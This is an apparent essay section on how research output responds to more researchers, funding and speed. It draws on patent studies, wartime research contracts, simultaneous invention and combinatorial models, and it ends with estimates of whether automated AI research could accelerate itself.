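Published estimates of the exponent on research input are mostly well below 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists three studies of US patents that put it between 0.12 and 0.34, and one study of several rich countries with estimates from 0.20 to 0.85. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of many earlier estimates, which averaged about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would raise discovery by only 15%. But the estimates showed signs of publication bias, and they tended to be higher in studies that used a method designed to deal with reverse causation.

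Erdil and colleagues add that λ can look too low if a study measures research by the number of patents and that number rises only because the law has changed.

Their own estimate for US productivity is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so the usual 95% range runs from about −0.3 to 2.9. That range includes severe duplication, no duplication and values that make little sense. They also studied four areas of software, but had only one measurement of progress in each. They started from a very broad guess with a median of 1 and ended with medians between 1.3 and 2.1. The 90% range for computer vision was 0.3 to 6, so these figures still depend heavily on the initial guess.

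Erdil and colleagues' best data come from the chess program Stockfish, because its efficiency and the work behind it didn't rise in step. They estimate λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, so ten times the input would make the program improve about 2.5 times as fast. However, they measured input by the number of tests on Stockfish's main testing platform, not the number of programmers. Developers may also run more tests when they have promising ideas. They looked for something that had changed the amount of testing without affecting progress in any other way, but found nothing suitable.

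### When outside events change research budgets

The Second World War changed research funding for reasons that came from outside research. From 1940 to 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities, worth over $9 billion at 2022 prices. Before the war, the government had paid for very little research outside agriculture. At the height of the war, it funded the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

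*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) divides US invention into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compares them by the share of their 1940s patents that came from contracts with the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). Patenting had followed similar trends in these clusters before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than those without OSRD funding. A cluster with twice the OSRD share of another had about 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970, relative to pre-war levels.

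The wartime contracts probably did more than make inventions happen earlier, because their effect across the country was still growing 25 years after they ended. If they had only changed the timing, we would expect a slump after the war and then a return to the old path. Electronics patenting in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of wartime radar research, rose nearly thirtyfold during the war and did slump afterwards, but by 1960 it had climbed to ten times the pre-war level.

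The contracts may instead have changed where people invented things. Gross and Sampat attribute the lasting growth mainly to firms and inventors gathering in the same places, since neither the wartime contractors' later patents nor continued government funding could explain it. A firm that moves from one county to another increases invention in the second but reduces it in the first. But US patenting also pulled ahead of foreign patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded, which suggests the country as a whole gained. Less invention in other technologies may still have offset some of that gain, because US invention shifted towards electronics and communications.

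These figures don't give a value for λ. If doubling research raised invention by 20% to 30%, λ would be between 0.26 and 0.38, but the figures are for a doubling in the share of patents that came from OSRD contracts, not in the number of researchers. The later effects also include new firms and new knowledge, so they combine λ with φ and other feedback.

Medical research offers a narrower test. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) assesses grant applications in review committees but funds them from the budgets of separate institutes, so similar applications can have different chances of funding. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay et al., 2019) used these rules to isolate differences in funding unrelated to how promising the research was. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms. This is good evidence that funding causes invention,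 but λ depends on whether the next $10 million would lead to as much invention as the last.

Gross and Sampat also cite Kantor and Whalley (2022), who studied the Cold War expansion of aerospace research and estimated a large increase in economic output for each dollar of public research. But output can rise without any change in the rate of invention.

The benefits of basic research can take decades to appear. Clancy (2021) reports that a scientific discovery often takes about 20 years to lead to a technology. Spending on later stages of research responds faster. When a disease becomes more profitable to treat, drug companies do more research on it, but mostly on products already close to market. A study that follows a funding increase for only five years could therefore make basic research look much less productive than it is.

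λ for money can also be lower than λ for researchers. If universities can't find enough good scientists, part of a larger budget will go on higher salaries or on less productive staff. Both would reduce the return on extra funding even if researchers never duplicated one another's work.

### Paying to finish sooner

Firms face the same question when they want to finish a project early. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked managers of industrial projects how much their projects would have cost on a shorter schedule, and their estimates generally rose as the schedule got shorter. In the simple model above, a project that costs twice as much when done in half the time has a λ of 0.5. But the managers were mostly judging schedules their firms had never tried.

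In software, extra people can even slow a project down. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, wrote in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later. New staff need training from colleagues who are already busy, and everyone has more people to keep informed. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the communication problem by assuming that n people finish a project in time:

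T = W/n + βn

W is the amount of work to divide, and β is the delay each extra person causes. The table uses Liang's illustrative values of 5,000 for W and 0.5 for β. For each team size, the last column gives λ, the percentage by which 1% more people speed up the project.

| People | Time to finish | λ at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 505 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 125 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 125 | −0.6 |

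Here, λ depends on team size. A team of ten gains almost the full benefit of an extra person, but a team of 200 takes as long as a team of 50. Separate laboratories needn't coordinate this closely, so science as a whole may not slow down in the same way. However, they are more likely to repeat each other's work if they don't communicate.

Coordination also limits the gains from faster individual work. In another of Liang's examples, AI lets each person produce ten times as much, but colleagues still have to combine the extra output. The best team size falls from 100 to 18, and the time needed falls from 100 to 55. If coordination also became ten times as fast, the original team of 100 would cut the time to 10.

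### Crash programmes

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, ask when an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project could greatly speed up AI research. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US output a year, a share equal to roughly $80 billion when the paper was written. The bomb took about three and a half years to build, and the Moon landing took eight years to achieve.

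Levin and Maas doubt that money alone could have produced an atomic bomb much earlier. They think the US government could have spent 40% of the country's output on the project from 1932 and probably still had no bomb by 1935. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, so nobody in 1932 could have divided the work into problems such as uranium enrichment and bomb design. Physicists could do so by 1942, and the Manhattan Project then developed several enrichment methods at once because nobody knew which would work. This was expensive, but trying them one after another would have taken longer.

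Levin and Maas use "surface area" to mean how easily people can divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. In the idea production function, λ would be low while a field still needs a few theoretical breakthroughs and higher once researchers know what the parts are. It's hard to tell in advance when a field has reached that point. From 1983 to 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year trying to build what people would now call artificial general intelligence. Levin and Maas think DARPA misjudged how much basic research remained.

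We should also be careful about drawing general lessons from the Manhattan Project and Apollo, because governments usually start such programmes when success already looks possible, and because people remember the successful ones better.

The COVID-19 vaccines show which stages of development money can speed up. Vaccines usually take years to develop, but the United States authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials and started manufacturing before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Large trials also helped, because a trial has to continue until enough participants have caught the disease, and 40,000 people will usually reach that number sooner than 4,000.

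Other stages would have taken as long with any budget. Participants had to wait three weeks between doses of the Pfizer vaccine, and the US regulator wanted half of them followed for at least two months after the second dose. Together, these waits account for about 12 of the 20 weeks between the start of the main trial and US authorisation. The vaccines also relied on years of earlier research into messenger RNA and related coronaviruses, which nobody could have fitted into 2020.

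### Why science might gain little from more scientists

Yudkowsky, who doubts that extra scientists help science much, judges that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite the huge increase in their number. He suggests several explanations:

- **Harder problems.** Problems may get harder about as fast as fields add scientists, which would mean a low φ rather than a low λ. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a strange coincidence, because science funding depends on politics.
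- **Serial depth.** Each important discovery may depend on the last one. Once the best people are working on the most important problems, everyone else may have little useful to do.
- **Slow acceptance.** The physicist Max Planck claimed that a new theory wins when its opponents die and a younger generation takes over. More scientists wouldn't make that happen sooner.
- **Few leading roles.** Companies with ten people often seem about as innovative as companies with 10,000. Yudkowsky wonders whether an organisation has room for only one to five "heroes", so that other talented people stop trying to become one. He admits that this mechanism isn't especially plausible.
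- **Poor training.** Universities may know how to teach people to publish papers without knowing how to produce good scientists. The number of real researchers would then have grown less than the official figures suggest.

Serial depth would limit machine researchers too. But they might avoid the problems with acceptance, leading roles and training that Yudkowsky mostly blames, so λ could be higher for them than for humans.

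His historical evidence can't settle the matter, because the hard-problems and duplicated-work economies both produce steady progress with a growing number of scientists. The wartime contracts are better evidence because funding changed suddenly. They count against the strongest version of his view, since the extra research seems to have led to more invention for decades, though some of that invention may have moved from elsewhere.

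Yudkowsky also uses a chess game to illustrate how poorly human thinking scales with the number of people. In 1999, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a team of more than 50,000 people over the internet. Four young chess stars coordinated the team and a fifth player advised it. About 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

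Yudkowsky's explanation is that people can share their conclusions but can't copy the understanding behind them. A player who analysed a position well couldn't copy her state of mind to a hundred others so that each could examine a different continuation. The players had to rely on argument and voting.

But the game is weak evidence that numbers don't help. Kasparov was reading the team's online discussions while they couldn't read his thoughts, and Yudkowsky later added a note that this substantially weakens his argument. Most of the voters were also much weaker players than Kasparov. Yudkowsky thinks the team played far better than any of its members could have alone, so numbers did help. And since Kasparov's brain ran at the same speed as everyone else's, the game compared numbers with skill, not with speed.

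### The novelty bottleneck

Liang makes a newer argument for speed over numbers, which concerns people who use AI systems for large tasks. Liang treats a task as a series of decisions and calls a decision novel if the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. People have to make the novel decisions themselves, check the AI's work and correct its errors. If a task contains 1,000 decisions and 10% are novel, the person makes 100 decisions, and a task twice as large requires 200. Better AI reduces the share that people have to handle, but their work still grows in proportion to the task.

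Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula for computers that work in parallel. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, N processors speed up the whole task by a factor of:

1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

With s at 10%, a thousand processors give a speed-up of 9.9, and no number can exceed ten.

If the formula applied to science, it would limit how much extra AI researchers could help. Liang suggests that if 90% of scientific work were routine and 10% were insights that depend on earlier insights, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would need at least about ten years to make a century of progress. But an AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could work through a year's chain of insights in less than four days.

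The model of human effort depends on five assumptions:

1. Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a similar amount of input.
2. Each decision is either novel or routine, and the share of novel ones stays constant.
3. Checking takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
4. People know what they want before the task begins.
5. The AI doesn't learn during the task.

Liang discusses how each could fail. One general instruction might settle many smaller decisions, or automated tests might do most of the checking. People would have to be even more involved if they discovered what they want only as the work proceeds, but an AI that chose its own goals wouldn't need them. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because the AI learns. If the share of the task that is new to the AI fell steadily as it gained experience, human effort could grow much more slowly than the task.

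Liang's simulations use the same assumptions, so they can't test them. Liang also concedes that the proportional growth of human effort is "essentially bookkeeping", since the assumptions imply it.

A bigger problem is that none of the five assumptions requires novel decisions to happen in sequence. The first almost implies the opposite, because different people could make independent decisions at the same time. Liang's team model divides this human work among n people. Liang therefore needs a separate assumption that insight is serial, and supports it by arguing that each breakthrough depends on understanding the one before.

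That may be true of successive breakthroughs, but more researchers could still make each one arrive sooner. Suppose there are ten approaches to a problem, each with an independent 10% chance of working within a year. One team trying one approach has a 10% chance of success, while ten teams trying one each have a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. Ten times as many researchers therefore make success within the year 6.5 times as likely, even though nobody can start on the next problem until a team succeeds.

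## Whether components or inventors set the date of an invention

On the component view, inventors often have to wait for the last missing part, and until it exists, extra teams can't complete the invention sooner. Once it exists, someone soon completes the invention, and often several people do so at about the same time. If effort or thought is the limit instead, parts should lie unused for long periods, and two people should rarely combine them in the same year.

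The two predictions are linked because both depend on how quickly people complete an invention once its parts exist. Suppose they do so at an average rate of r per year. The average wait is then 1/r years. If news of the invention takes a year to spread, the chance that someone else makes it independently in that year is 1 − e^(−r). With r at 0.5, the average wait is two years and 39% of inventions have a second inventor. With r at 0.02, the average wait is 50 years and only 2% do. Simultaneous inventions and long delays are therefore both evidence about r.

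### Several inventors at once

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. The writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes two of their examples. Five men had claims to the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

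The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 cases of multiple discovery by 1961. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that a discovery becomes almost inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are concentrating on the problem, perhaps because of "emerging social needs". Merton's account therefore depends on effort as well as components.

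Lists like these show that simultaneous invention happens, but not how often, because they leave out inventions that had only one inventor. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) instead examined about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. In 72 cases, more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The total rises to 105 if it includes serious failed attempts and workable descriptions, such as the patent Julius Lilienfeld filed in 1926 for a transistor he probably never built.

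Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews attempts to do the same for ordinary research, which give much lower figures.

| Ideas counted | Share with more than one independent inventor or discoverer |
|---|---|
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% (55% with failed attempts and descriptions) |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Projects of scientists surveyed in 1966 | About 2.5% |
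| US patents, about 1996–2012 | About 0.02% |

The protein figure is the most reliable of these, because biologists deposit almost every structure in a shared database before publication. The patent figure compares 1,329 legal disputes over who invented something first with 6.3 million patents. It leaves out anyone who gave up after learning that someone else had invented the same thing first.

Important ideas have more people looking for them, which probably explains much of the difference. Papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2% to 3% chance of making a discovery each year, there is a better than even chance that nobody else will make it within 20 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody else will falls to 12%.

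Simultaneous invention could therefore reflect shared demand instead of newly available parts. Potter gives examples of both. Once people understood electricity, many thought of using it for signals, motors and lights. But seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel, and Potter suggests this was because rust was such a common problem. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley also lists market demand among the causes of simultaneous invention, along with cheaper materials.

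The miners' safety lamp was fairly clearly a response to demand. In 1812, an explosion at Felling colliery in northern England killed 92 people. Within about three years, William Clanny, Humphry Davy and George Stephenson had each developed a safety lamp. Oil lamps and wire gauze were old, although Davy also had to discover that flames don't pass through fine gauze. A list of simultaneous inventions would include both the safety lamp and the electric railway, even though new parts explain the railway much better than the lamp.

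Potter found no clear change in the share of inventions with multiple inventors between 1800 and 1970, although the number of people doing research grew enormously. On the simple model above, more inventors should produce more duplicates. Perhaps the inventors spread out over more problems, or the problems got harder. News also travelled faster, leaving less time for anyone to repeat an invention without hearing about it. We can't tell from the share alone which of these explanations is right.

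### Parts that lay unused

Crawford (2022) argues that a late invention needs explaining only if it took abnormally long to appear after it was technically possible and had a market. Many famous delays fail this test. The hypodermic needle had little use before there were drugs worth injecting, such as morphine, and few people needed a safety brake for lifts before lifts became common.

Potter tried to measure such delays by asking the AI model Claude when each invention on his list first became possible. The blog (Roughly) Daily reports the results for 166 inventions. Claude gave one date for when each invention was "plausible" and a later one for when it would have been "straightforward". 90% of the inventions appeared no more than 50 years after their "straightforward" date. But 30 inventions had an average gap of more than a century, and eight had a gap of more than 1,000 years. Nearly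 all the inventions with long gaps were made before 1900.

These dates are an AI's guesses, as Potter acknowledges, and they may make the waits look too short. Histories of an invention usually describe the parts its inventor used, so it is easy to conclude that all of them were necessary. The list also leaves out anything that people could have invented by 1970 but hadn't, such as something that became possible in 1950 but that nobody thought of until 2000.

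The bicycle shows how hard it can be to decide when an invention's parts became available. In 1817, Karl von Drais built the dandy horse, a wooden two-wheeler that riders pushed along with their feet. It needed little more than wheels and a steerable frame, so someone could have built it in antiquity, which puts the delay at well over a thousand years. But the dandy horse was not a practical means of transport, and Potter argues that useful bicycles needed the manufacturing methods of the later 19th century. The chain-driven safety bicycle, which resembled a modern bicycle, reached the market in 1885. Measured from the arrival of those methods, the delay was at most a few decades.

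Some of the later parts existed because people were already riding bicycles. In 1869, the Paris bicycle mechanic Jules Suriray patented ball bearings for bicycles. Robert Thomson had patented an air-filled tyre for carriages in the 1840s, but few people bought it. John Dunlop reinvented it in 1888 for his son's tricycle, and cyclists soon adopted it. If someone had built a dandy horse in 1617, riders might have demanded better bearings and tyres much sooner, though they would still have lacked cheap steel. The date of the useful bicycle therefore depended partly on materials from other industries and partly on when people started trying to build one.

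Other delays had more to do with the risks of testing. The delay for general anaesthetic is one of the longest on Potter's list, and finding a safe dose was extremely dangerous. The Japanese surgeon Hanaoka Seishu blinded his wife while perfecting his anaesthetic. A few inventions, such as the safety pin, may have come late only because nobody had thought of them.

Mathematics offers a better test of whether ideas appear as soon as they are possible, because it needs almost no physical parts. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation. Clancy cites the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. The Americans presumably had most of the knowledge they needed, but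 too few people working in that area. This is only one anecdote, however, and Clancy suspects that the most important ideas either spread between the two countries or were discovered in both.

Even if every invention appeared soon after its parts, more inventors could still speed up progress, because inventors make the parts too. Suppose a technology depends on a chain of ten inventions, and each appears five years after the previous one makes it possible. The chain takes 50 years. If doubling the number of inventors halved every wait, it would take 25. In both cases, each invention would seem to follow promptly from its parts.

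The component view is more convincing for a single field, where progress often has to wait for parts from other fields. Potter notes that the aeroplane needed a light enough engine, and the turbojet needed better compressors and heat-resistant steels. Doubling the number of aircraft designers in 1850 might therefore have achieved very little.

### Two centuries of patents

In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how inventors combine technologies. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. For example, one code covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measurement and testing. The study treats each code as a component. A patent with codes A and B counts as a new combination if no earlier patent has exactly that pair.

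In the 2014 preprint, Youn and colleagues report that patents, codes and combinations grew exponentially together until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, but patents and combinations kept growing. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination, a share that stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries. Patents also became more likely to combine several technologies. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12% by the end of the period.

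The rate of invention did not follow the size of this pool. The patent system had about 150,000 codes by the late 19th century and has about 161,000 now, an increase of 7%, so the number of possible pairs rose by only about 15%. Yet more than half of all US patents date from after 1980. We would expect this from Weitzman's limit, since 161,000 codes form about 13 billion pairs, far more than anyone could test.

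*On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (2016) repeats the prediction that combination makes invention grow faster than exponentially. The US patent record counts against this, because patents did not grow that fast even while the number of patent codes was rising quickly. However, early inventors were rushing to patent technologies that already existed, so the first decades aren't a reliable test.

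Patent codes are also an imperfect measure of components. When the patent office creates a code, it applies the code to any older patent that fits, so a category that examiners recognised in 1950 can appear in the data as a technology from 1860. This could exaggerate the slowdown in new codes. A successful invention can also become part of later ones without getting its own code. Ogburn's pool of components may therefore have kept growing long after the number of codes levelled off.

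The patents show that inventors reuse existing combinations far more often than they would by chance. Among patents with several codes, the share that stayed within one broad class of technology was about half before 1930, fell to about 30% after the Second World War and then returned to about half. Inventors seem to find most of their opportunities near what already works, so the number of distant combinations may matter little to them.

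*Scientific Creativity* (2021) cites an analysis of 100 major discoveries and 100 inventions, which found that all 200 were combinations. But if every invention counts as a combination, this finding doesn't show whether a shortage of parts or a shortage of inventors delayed any particular one.

### When parts affect one another

Having the parts is not enough if they don't work well together. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, model a technology in which changing one part also changes the cost of others. Inventors pick a part at random, redesign it along with everything it affects, and keep the result only if the total cost of those parts falls. Let d be the number of parts that each change affects, including the part itself. The simplest version works as follows:

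1. With one part, a new design has a random cost between 0 and 1. If the current cost is c, the chance that the new design is cheaper is c.
2. A cheaper design costs c/2 on average, so the average fall per attempt is c × c/2, or c²/2. After many attempts, t, the cost is roughly proportional to 1/t.
3. If each change affects d parts, all of them get new random costs. Once costs are low, the chance of lowering their total is proportional to c^d.
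4. The average fall per attempt is then proportional to c^(d+1), which makes the cost proportional to 1/t^(1/d).

If very cheap designs are rarer than in this example, d becomes γd, where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part. The table uses γ = 1. The model also fits the idea production function. If performance is 1/c and each researcher makes a fixed number of attempts a year, then λ is 1 and φ is 1 − γd.

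| Parts each change affects (d) | Cost after the number of attempts doubles | Attempts needed to cut cost to a tenth | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many | 0 |
| 2 | 71% | 100 times as many | −1 |
| 3 | 79% | 1,000 times as many | −2 |
| 4 | 84% | 10,000 times as many | −3 |

When γd is 3, costs fall by about 20% each time the number of attempts doubles. Studies of experience curves often find a fall of this size when cumulative production doubles. The implied φ of −2 is also close to Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, but this may be a coincidence, since one figure is for single products and the other is for the whole economy.

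The number of parts doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement in this model. A machine with 1,000 parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each change affects the same number of parts. But one part that is harder to improve can slow the whole product. Suppose most parts can be improved by changing two parts, while improving the battery always means changing four. The other parts get cheaper faster, so the battery eventually accounts for most of the cost, and the whole product then improves at the battery's rate. McNerney and colleagues find that progress also becomes more erratic, with long pauses between large improvements.

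Such differences might help explain why improvement rates vary so much, from 3% to 65% a year across the 28 kinds of technology that Magee and colleagues measured. The engineer Daniel Whitney has argued that machines designed to carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than computer chips. The machines' parts have to match one another to transfer power efficiently, and designers often make one part do several jobs to save space.

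This fits the rapid improvement of chips, but it does not test the model. McNerney and colleagues propose testing it by comparing engineers' maps of which parts affect which with each technology's record of improvement, though they warn that γ would be hard to measure separately. The model assumes that inventors try designs at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, so it probably overstates how hard improvement is. With γ = 1, φ cannot exceed 0, but the estimate for chips is 0.8.

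A larger pool of components can therefore make new inventions possible while making each one harder to improve. If attempts grow by 12% a year and γ is 1, costs eventually fall by about 6% a year when each change affects two parts, but by only 3% when it affects four. Designers can avoid some of this slowdown by keeping parts independent, so that a better battery, for example, doesn't require a new motor. US patents now combine more technologies than they did in the 19th century, but patent codes don't record how strongly the parts affect one another.

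## AI research as a test of the three explanations

An AI company can change the inputs to its research one at a time, which no country has been able to do. It can hire more staff, buy more computing power for experiments, run more copies of an AI system that does research, or run each copy faster. In the combined equation, N includes both staff and copies, and s is the speed of the copies. Progress is also easier to measure than in most fields, because researchers can check how much computation a new training method needs to match the results of an old one.

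So far, companies have made little public use of these advantages. They publish few figures on their inputs, and the known inputs have grown together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, while the supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year.

### The loop from better algorithms to better research

The model of AI progress by Cunningham and colleagues is a loop with three steps:

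1. Researchers find better algorithms, which reduce the computation needed to train an AI system to a given standard.
2. With the same training computation, the company can then build a more capable system.
3. The more capable system contributes more to research, which finds further algorithms.

With staff and computing power fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

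This is the total feedback exponent in another form. If the second and third factors are a and b, the exponent is φ + λab. When φ is below 1, the exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ/(1−φ) × a × b exceeds 1.

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes the return to research 1. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training computation, or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. Each index point must then raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate by itself.

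Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. The AI company Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

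Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's answer is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they expect the effect to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. So each of the latest index points could have an effect of more than 9%.

The threshold is uncertain too. The table shows how it changes with other estimates of algorithmic progress they list, if research effort still triples every year. The last column gives the effect as a fraction, so 0.15 is the 15% mentioned above.

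| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Effect needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 3.5-fold (all software) | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| 10-fold (all software) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With the highest estimate, the required effect falls below 0.09, and progress would already be accelerating by itself. The growth rate of research effort is also a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows how they split their budgets between staff, experiments and running AI workers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the return to research is lower than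 1 unless algorithms are also improving faster.

The effect of capability on research is the least certain number. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it, but they suggest an indirect way to estimate it. Older data imply that a one-point rise in the capability index is equivalent to having roughly 15% to 30% more AI workers. If companies spend efficiently, multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers gives the effect on research. By this method, reaching the 15% effect needed for the loop to sustain itself would take half the research budget if a point is equivalent to 30% more workers, and the entire budget if it is equivalent to 15% more.

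### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what happens once AI systems can do all the research. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips do twice as much research. Progress accelerates if the return to research is above 1, for the same reason as in Clancy's parable of robot inventors.

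The question then is whether the return exceeds 1. Forethought collects central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for learning efficiency in video games and similar tasks, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. It argues that these figures leave out new abilities and some improvements, such as better ways of using a trained model. Each of these two omissions might double the return, so Forethought's best guess is 1 to 4. Because past progress relied on growing computing power, it lowers this range to 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed.

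The two possible doublings and the later cut are judgements, and they matter more than the data because any one of them could move the return across the threshold. The case shows that acceleration on fixed hardware is plausible, but I would not infer a probability from the range.

Progress could be very fast even without acceleration. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in less than a year. With a return of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and efficiency in the equation becomes infinite in less than three months.

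One objection is that training a new system can take months. Forethought replies that companies could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. As with other kinds of waiting, this works if every round shortens the wait by at least some fixed percentage. Companies might also improve existing systems without retraining them from scratch.

Another objection is that automated research might improve only some abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating research and development is not enough for superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI might become very good at work that is easy to check, such as making training cheaper, without gaining the broader abilities that other industries need.

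Even the cost of training could stop falling. Suppose training has two stages that each make up half the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that stage 100 times as efficient would cut the total cost by about half, and improving it further would hardly help. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until someone improved the other stage.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

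If AI workers become abundant while computing power for experiments stays fixed, they may run out of ways to test their ideas. They could make up for some of this by planning experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labor can substitute for computing power.

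Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of research computing to staff when staff become 1% more expensive relative to computing. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can replace experiments well enough for their growing number to keep speeding up progress. Growth then accelerates with AI workers as good as human researchers if φ + λ is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power eventually limits research however many workers there are, so growth accelerates only if φ alone is above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider such a high φ fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to make growth accelerate.

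Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. They analysed them in two ways:

- **Computing power.** Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers can easily replace computing power.
- **Large experiments.** If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the latest models, they became more expensive relative to wages, because the models grew so quickly. The elasticity is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

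The next table shows what these values would mean if a company gained research workers but no extra computing power. It assumes that workers and experiments start with equal weight in research.

| Elasticity | Research output with 10 times the workers | With 1,000 times the workers | With unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 16 times | 325 times |
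| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change | No change |

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always one third of training computing. This assumption made the number of large experiments a company could run constant. The ratio may also be wrong, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024.

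The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. But the table shows that 0.89 would still allow a great deal of progress before computing power became a hard limit. Whether the elasticity is slightly above or below 1 matters much less for the first few years than for whether growth can accelerate forever.

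### Algorithms that work better on a larger scale

The need for large experiments depends on whether small ones can show which algorithms will work at a large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a reason to doubt that they can. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without some of the main improvements, and most of the improvements raised efficiency less than twofold. Even with other researchers' estimates for improvements the team didn't test, the total gain for small models was below 100-fold.

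Most of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with the amount of computation, from about eightfold at one level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and all the other improvements counted contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

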